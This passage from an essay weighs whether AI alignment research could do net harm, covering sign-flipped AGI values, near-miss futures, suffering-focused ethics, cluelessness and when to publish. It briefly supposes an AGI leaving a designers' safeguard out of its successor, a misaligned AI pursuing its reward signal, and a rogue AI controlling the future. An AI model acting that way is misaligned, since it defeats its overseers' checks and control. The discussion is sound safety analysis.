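One apparent fix, which Yudkowsky thinks would fail, is to make the AGI's values rank something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it, as worse than everything else. If the sign flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with that paper instead of torment. Yudkowsky's objection is that the AGI could work out that nobody would ever produce the paper if its values didn't mention it, so it would have a reason to leave that item out when designing its successor.

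Yudkowsky would prefer not to give an early AGI a full description of human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from examples, people could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Flipping a sign in such a system might still kill everyone, but it wouldn't make the system aim for anything worse. Yudkowsky doesn't think designers can stay as far from extinction as from fates worse than death, because any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so they should be easier to avoid.

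This counts against research on learning human values. Kokotajlo agreed when St. Jules asked him, but added that the situation was complicated. The same reasoning also suggests that research can aim for a better split between success and the near miss. If a more limited design meant that research added 7 points to success instead of 9, but only 0.1 to the near miss, the change in the first example would go from −1 to +6.

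One reader of Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* comments that an AGI that treats death and worse fates alike won't care which it causes if it has to choose, and would refuse to help a severely ill person who begs to die. Another asks how a system could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since wanting to be free of pain means preferring that to being in pain. A narrow enough task may avoid the second problem, because a system can do a lot of useful work without a general account of what people want. The first problem seems harder to avoid. An AGI that doesn't distinguish between extinction and something worse is safer if its goals get reversed, but more dangerous if it has to choose between them.

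### How likely is a near miss?

Estimates of this probability can differ widely. In a discussion of *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, one commenter thought that if humans survive, the default outcome is a near miss with large amounts of suffering, because there is a "deep pit around the peak" of full alignment.

Vanessa Kosoy was sceptical. She expects that when alignment fails, the AI will usually either pursue a flawed substitute for what people want, such as keeping its reward signal on, or be taken over by a part of the system with alien goals. Either would usually leave a universe without people, because people are complicated to specify and such goals are unlikely to include them. Since misaligned AI would rarely leave survivors and aligned AI always would, most worlds with survivors must be aligned ones if alignment is reasonably likely to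 succeed.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let A be the probability of alignment and s the probability that people survive misaligned AI. Then

*P(misaligned | people survive) = s(1 − A) / [s(1 − A) + A].*

If A is 30% and s is 5% (both figures are invented), the result is about 10%.

The reply was that full alignment is extremely unlikely, and that many forms of partial misalignment would keep people alive but leave out something they need for a good life. If A is 2% and s is 20%, the result is about 91%. Kosoy's reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the values of A and s, and the thread contains only intuitions about them.

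Even if Kosoy is right, near misses could still determine whether research does good. With numbers like hers, people survive misaligned AI in 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% of all futures. If each of those futures were worth −1,000, they would subtract 35 units of expected value, while success would add only 30. The probability given survival measures how surprised survivors should be to find themselves in a near miss, not how much near misses matter in total. It also leaves out suffering in worlds without people. An AGI could kill everyone and then create other minds that suffer, and another part of the discussion was about whether AI systems competing for resources might themselves suffer.

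### How the verdict depends on values

The numbers on the scale are partly moral judgements. A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness, giving equal amounts of each the same weight. Others give priority to preventing suffering, and some think creating extra happy beings has little or no value. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, calls a view downside-focused if in practice it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it puts great importance on bringing about very good futures.

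Upside-focused and downside-focused views differ most sharply over a flawed paradise, where, say, 99% of lives are happy and 1% are miserable. This is close to the best possible future on an upside-focused view, but on a strongly downside-focused view it can be worse than the world continuing as it is, because 1% of an astronomical population could be far more people than have ever lived.

The following invented example uses the same shift in probability as before. The wide miss loses ten percentage points, of which nine go to success and one goes to the near miss. Successful alignment now leads to a slightly flawed future.

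| | Happiness | Suffering | Value if both count equally | Value if suffering counts double | Value if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 101 | 1 | +100 | +99 | −1 |
| Near miss | 0 | 500 | −500 | −1,000 | −500 |
| Wide miss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in expected value | | | +4 | −1.1 | −5.1 |

The three people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether the research is net-negative. A moderate priority for suffering is enough to reverse the verdict here, since the break-even weight is about 1.8.

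But the verdict also depends on how much suffering each kind of miss contains. If a near miss contained 1,000 units of suffering, a classical utilitarian would reject this research too. If a wide miss contained 60 units, even someone who counted only suffering would support it, because it would produce a gain of 0.9. Gloor thinks alignment work is probably positive on downside-focused views, and more so if people take precautions against the worst failures, but he doubts that reducing extinction risk in general is positive on those views.

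Tomasik uses a calculation to show why people who want to prevent suffering should be careful about what they put into an AGI. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AGI to prevent suffering can remove at most that millionth, but if that goal is reversed, the AGI creates all the suffering that is possible. By this simple reckoning, the teaching does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal is more than one in a million. Someone who wants more of a rare good, such as happiness, has less to fear from a reversal of that goal alone, because there isn't much of it to lose. Tomasik made up the millionth for illustration, and he doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall.

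Each moral view has something in its favour. On the classical view, the lives that a good future would contain count, and many people would find it strange to see no loss in an empty universe where billions of happy beings might have lived. Someone who counted only suffering would have to prefer that empty universe to a paradise in which one person had a headache. In favour of the suffering-focused view, happiness for some people doesn't help others who are in agony, and people who never exist can't miss a happy life. As Gloor describes it, upside-focused people think the other side gives up too much good to prevent suffering, while downside-focused people think the other side accepts extreme suffering too easily. Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form.

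Some research avoids much of this disagreement. In his 2016 paper, Gloor recommends solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress on alignment is less likely to lead to one. He also suggests giving an AGI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal, which would replace its main goal if the main goal failed certain safety checks. If this turned a near miss into a wide miss, the outcome would improve in all three columns of the last table. But the checks would have to single out only the near misses that are worse than extinction. People with tolerable lives under a flawed AI, and some hope of improving them, would not want the backup goal to take over.

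## Judging research when the sign is uncertain

Estimates of a project's effects are often too wide to show whether it helps. Suppose a project makes systems safer, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, but also speeds up AI development, which raises the risk by 0.05 to 0.6 points. At best, the net change in risk is 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45 points, and at worst it is 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 points.

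### Finding the input that decides the sign

This range contains no probabilities, so it doesn't imply that the project is as likely to do harm as good. But we can find out which estimate is more worth improving by supposing that we knew one of them exactly.

| What we learn | Change in risk | Does it settle the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is 0.1 | −0.05 to +0.5 | No |
| The benefit is 0.5 | −0.45 to +0.1 | No |
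| The harm is 0.05 | −0.45 to −0.05 | Yes, the project helps |
| The harm is 0.6 | +0.1 to +0.5 | Yes, the project does harm |

A reviewer should estimate the harm first, because learning its exact size would settle the sign if it turned out to be below 0.1 or above 0.5, the two ends of the range for the benefit. Learning the exact benefit would never settle the sign, because the range for the harm extends past both of those ends.

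It helps to split the harm into the length of the speed-up and the risk added by each month lost. Suppose the project brings AGI forward by half a month to two months, and each month lost adds 0.1 to 0.3 points of risk. Multiplying these gives the original range of 0.05 to 0.6 points. A reviewer can look for evidence about the speed-up, such as whether companies use the method in their products and how soon somebody else would have published it. If the speed-up were only half a month, the harm would be at most 0.15 points, and the change in risk would lie between −0.45 and +0.05 points. Evidence about the risk added by each month lost is much harder to find, since that risk depends on what people would do with the extra time.

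The range also assumes that the largest benefit can occur with the smallest harm, and the smallest benefit with the largest harm. This may be impossible. If both effects depend on how many developers adopt the method, wide adoption might produce a benefit of 0.5 and a harm of 0.6, while little adoption produces 0.1 and 0.05. The change in risk then lies only between −0.05 and +0.1. If both effects grow linearly with adoption, the project starts to do net harm a third of the way from little to wide adoption. Judging whether the project does net harm therefore requires a forecast of adoption.

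### Settling on a best estimate

If no more evidence is available, one can assign a probability to each possibility and choose the option with the higher expected value. In the original example, someone who considers every number in each range equally likely would expect a benefit of 0.3 points and a harm of 0.325. By this estimate, the project raises risk by 0.025 points in expectation, making it slightly harmful overall.

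But someone else might consider each doubling equally likely, so that the harm is as likely to fall between 0.05 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.2. This is a natural assumption when we are unsure of even the rough size of a quantity. The expected benefit is then about 0.25 points and the expected harm about 0.22, so the project lowers risk by about 0.03 points. The two people disagree about whether the project lowers risk, even though they have the same evidence.

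Greaves's *Cluelessness* discusses the general problem. According to the principle of indifference, we should consider two possibilities equally likely if we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions because there are many ways to divide up the possibilities, especially when they lie on a continuous scale.

Greaves still thinks that some restricted version is true, and uses it to dismiss what she calls simple cluelessness. Helping an old lady across the road could change which children other people conceive, and one of those children could become a dictator. But not helping her could have the same result. The two possibilities are symmetrical, so they cancel out in the expected value.

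Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to expect that one act's unforeseen consequences will be much better than another's, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. The same seems true of the arguments that a piece of safety research will prevent accidents and that it will hasten deployment.

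### Refusing to settle on one

In such cases, a person might reasonably have imprecise credences, meaning that a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, represents their beliefs. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) considers the maximality rule, under which such a person should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value according to every function in the set. If both calculations above belong in the set, the person has no preference between doing the project and not doing it, and may choose either.

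Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between a charity that gives out bednets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Tiny changes in the chance of human extinction could matter more than everything else the charities do, and nobody knows whether either charity raises or lowers that chance. So even a person who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the bednets. Mogensen expects a similar result for work aimed directly at the far future, including efforts to reduce extinction risk from AI, because there is so little evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims.

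DiGiovanni (2026) goes further in *Cluelessness*. He argues that to prefer one act to another for its total consequences, we need a reason to expect that we would rate it higher if we could add them all up. We have no such reason when we understand the consequences too coarsely, and he thinks this is true of every pair of acts. Nor can we assume that the consequences nobody has thought of yet cancel out, he argues, because discovering a new consequence should change what we expect of the undiscovered ones. For example, someone who learns that a safety method made AI easier to sell might suspect that other methods have had commercial effects nobody has noticed.

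DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with work on AI control, using inputs that he calls wild guesses. In one version, the work makes it two percentage points less likely that a rogue AI permanently controls the future, and one point more likely that benevolent humans do. If the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 and the humans' future is worth 2, the work adds 0.0058 to expected value. If the humans' future is worth only 0.2, the work subtracts 0.0122. With the other inputs fixed, the break-even value is about 1.4, so the work does good only if benevolent humans would make the future roughly twice as good as the rogue AI would. Many people will find 0.2 absurdly low for a future run by benevolent humans, but he replies that any narrower range of values would be just as arbitrary.

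### The best reply on each side

The maximality rule can lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. Mogensen describes a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever happens. But if a person's probability for the claim ranges from, say, 20% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value at some probability in that range. The rule therefore allows the person to decline both bets, one after the other, which someone with a single probability would never do.

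Another objection is that the argument would apply to almost everything. Greaves notes that choosing a degree or a job, or deciding whether to have children, also involves good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people use their judgement and don't feel clueless. She thinks the view that everyone simply settles on a credence may turn out to be right. A commenter in the forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* makes the same comparison with decisions about one's own interests, and argues that our mean estimates will surely differ between problems even if the ranges are very wide.

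DiGiovanni replies that we understand everyday problems much better and have a record of handling them successfully. We have no such record for the total consequences of our acts, so we can't assume that our intuitions about them are even slightly better than chance. In response to the objection that people have to choose something, he agrees that they do, but says this gives them no reason to think that one option has better consequences.

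The best objection to relying on a single estimate is therefore that the estimate may be arbitrary. In the example, the verdict depends on whether one spreads probability evenly over numbers or over doublings, which would be an odd reason to cancel a research programme. The best reply to DiGiovanni is that arbitrariness comes in degrees. How a project affects the risk of catastrophe over the next twenty years is a much narrower question than how it affects the whole future, and a reviewer can sometimes find enough evidence to answer the narrower one. If evidence showed that the harm in the example was below 0.1 points, the project would lower risk according to every probability function, and both rules would favour it.

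Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which causes do the most good, but he doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* explores a middle way, on which a person can have more or less justification for a preference even when the probability functions disagree. But counting how many functions favour an act requires deciding how much weight to give each one, and imprecise credences were meant to avoid that kind of choice.

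Cluelessness also doesn't justify stopping research, because if we can't tell whether a project does good or harm, we can't tell whether cancelling it would be better. DiGiovanni accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. For a research project, these might include keeping promises to colleagues and not exposing people to risks without their consent.

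A more cautious rule, Γ-maxmin, does sometimes favour stopping. It ranks acts by their lowest expected value across the set of functions. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The rule is also easy to misapply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on one view the baseline risk is 20% and a project lowers it by 0.45 percentage points, while on another it is 5% and the project raises it by 0.5 points. Someone who looks only at the changes will reject the project, because the worst change is an increase of 0.5 points. But the rule compares the worst total risks, which are 20% without the project and 19.55% with it, so it favours the project.

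### Harm or no effect

Paul Christiano thinks people who worry about doing harm often worry about the wrong thing. He argues that once someone is seriously trying to do good, the possibility that their work won't matter is usually much more important than the possibility that it will do more harm than good.

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of lowering risk by 0.1 points, a 1% chance of raising it by 0.1 points, and otherwise no effect (the numbers are invented). Removing the chance of harm would improve the expected result by 0.001 points, while doubling the chance of success would improve it by 0.01. The researcher should therefore put most of their effort into making the project work. This conclusion depends on the possible harm being about as large as the possible benefit. If the possible harm were a full point instead, the expected benefit would be zero.

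Christiano doesn't expect such large accidental harms, because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort. Even if he tried to speed up AI full-time, he would be a tiny part of that field, whereas he is a much larger part of the small field of AI safety. If 200,000 people worked on making AI more capable and 2,000 on making it safer (again invented figures), one more person would add about a hundred times as much, proportionally, to the safety workforce as to the capabilities workforce. Someone objected that if safety researchers are right about important things that the rest of the field has missed, they may contribute more to capabilities per person than other researchers do, and RLHF may be an example.

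He makes exceptions for people who seek political power or set out to undermine others' plans, and he sympathizes with great caution in biosecurity, where it does seem easier to make things worse than better. He also agrees that about half of well-intentioned acts probably make the world worse in hindsight, but this is simple cluelessness and no reason to expect harm beforehand. When asked how his own research might turn out to have been harmful, he still named several ways, such as crowding out people who would do better work, persuading others of false conclusions, or giving irresponsible projects an excuse to claim they were contributing to alignment.

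Some people who look at such projects disagree with him. One funder of AI-related work, mainly on governance, reported that every time they assessed a proposal, they concluded it was nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive. The funder therefore paid mostly for training people and building knowledge. Steven Byrnes, in his exchange with Michael St. Jules, thought this was less true of technical research. He compared an overcautious researcher to a firefighter who won't spray a burning wall because anything could happen if the wall gets wet. He argued that a clear benefit should outweigh a vague worry, but not a harm that is equally clear and large. St. Jules accepted the principle but thought the harms from much safety research were specific enough to count. His test was whether a reasonable person could disagree that the tradeoff was good, which is demanding because reasonable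 people disagree about so much in this field.

### Judging a portfolio

Lukas Gloor suggests judging a set of projects together. He finds it hard to say whether a bit more alignment work raises or lowers s-risks. But because the connection is indirect and the sign uncertain, he expects alignment work to affect s-risks less than work aimed directly at them. People could therefore support a set of projects that includes alignment work and still reduces s-risks on balance.

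Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment work changes expected suffering by between −2 and +3 units, and targeted work reduces it by 4 to 6 units. Doing both would reduce expected suffering by 1 to 8 units, even if the alignment work alone would increase it.

This doesn't show that the alignment work is good, because a successful package can contain a harmful project. If the targeted work would go ahead anyway, adding the alignment work could still increase suffering by 3 units. Gloor's proposal makes more sense as a compromise between people with different values. Those who care most about a flourishing future get alignment research, and those who care most about suffering get a package that reduces it. The compromise works only if the targeted research gets done, so a funder who relies on it should pay for both.

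The case for judging projects together is stronger when their risks offset each other, as in Elga's bets. Suppose one project lowers risk by 1.5 points if a single company is far ahead and raises it by 1 point if several are racing, while another lowers risk by 1.5 points if several are racing and raises it by 1 point if one is far ahead. Together they lower risk by half a point in either situation. Reviewers who assess each project alone and reject any that could do harm will reject both.

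### Continuing for now

Another reason to start a project of uncertain sign is that people may learn more about its effects and can stop if it proves harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full programme is equally likely to lower risk by 0.3 points or raise it by 0.35. Committing to it now raises expected risk by 0.025 points. A pilot would reveal which effect the programme has, but would add 0.02 points of risk. If the funder runs the pilot and continues only if the programme lowers risk, the expected change is 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.13 points. With the option to stop, the project lowers expected risk instead of raising it.

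Funded programmes are hard to stop. Staff and students depend on them, funders don't like to admit mistakes, and the people best able to judge the results are often those who could lose their jobs if the programme ends. In the example, the pilot is worth running only if the chance that the programme continues despite bad results is below about 74%, so the pilot can be worthwhile even if the programme would more likely than not continue.

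Harm is more serious if it happens before anyone can stop it. If the pilot alone added 0.15 points of risk by publishing the programme's main idea, it would be worthless even if the funder were certain to stop after bad news. Nobody could have withdrawn RLHF once other companies were using it. The argument for continuing is therefore strongest for work that stays private until somebody has checked its effects. It also helps to decide in advance which results would end the programme, and to have someone who doesn't work on the programme make the decision.

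Waiting can preserve options too. DiGiovanni says that saving resources until the situation is clearer might be justified even if most other projects aren't. But AI development continues in the meantime, and safety research may come too late if a dangerous system is already in use.

### Whether to publish

A researcher who has already done the work can still withhold the results. One proposed test for whether to publish uses a simple model in which AI becomes dangerous once capabilities reach some unknown level, and people are safe if enough alignment progress comes first. Under this test, a researcher should publish a result only if it adds more alignment progress per unit of capability progress than other research will.

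Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this test isn't sufficient, because the comparison may leave out the researcher's own future work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before capabilities reach the dangerous level, the rest of the world will produce 10 units of alignment and 100 of capability, and the researcher's other results will add 10 of each. A new result would add 1 unit of alignment and 9 of capability. It passes the test because its ratio is slightly better than the world's 1 to 10. But its 9 units of capability bring the dangerous level closer, displacing other research that would have added the same amount of capability. All the other research together produces 20 units of alignment for 110 of capability, so the displaced part would have produced about 1.6 units of alignment. Publishing the new result therefore loses about 0.6 units of alignment overall.

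Her other objection is that if the world's research is on average heading for failure, a result with the average ratio does harm even though it doesn't change the ratio. In that case, people will succeed only if progress goes unusually well, and the result moves everyone further along the expected path, leaving less time for such luck.

The model also greatly simplifies by treating alignment and capability as single quantities that add up. Measures of capability spillover can help estimate the ratio for a particular method, but they miss commercial effects. Withholding research has drawbacks too, since other researchers can't find mistakes in work they haven't seen, and someone else may publish the same idea a year later. There is often a better option than publishing everything or nothing. Byrnes recommends looking for changes to a publication that remove the risk and keep the benefit. For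 example, a team might publish a test that exposes a failure, but share the method for fixing it only with developers whose models can already fail that way.

### What to ask of a claim of net harm

Someone reviewing a claim that some research is net-negative can ask the following questions in order. The early ones are easier to answer and may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **What exactly is the claim about?** It may concern one job, one project or the whole field.
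2. **What would happen otherwise?** The answer should include who else would do the work, how soon and how well.
3. **Does the evidence concern a change?** Evidence that a world with aligned AI is dangerous isn't enough.
4. **Which effects are missing?** A critic may leave out the accidents that the research prevents, and a defender may leave out faster deployment.
5. **How bad is each outcome, and on whose values?** A lower chance of catastrophe can still come with greater expected harm.
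6. **How large is each effect?** If nobody can give a number, a range will do, provided its author says where it came from and whether the effects tend to rise and fall together.
7. **Which estimate decides the sign, and what evidence would narrow it?** If such evidence is cheap and would arrive before the harm does, it is worth getting before reaching a verdict.
8. **Could a different version of the project avoid the harm?** If limiting access or delaying publication would be enough, the research can go ahead in that form.
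9. **If the sign is still unknown, what is the decision based on?** A reviewer who recommends stopping at this point should say whether the reason is a best estimate, a rule about worst cases or something other than consequences.
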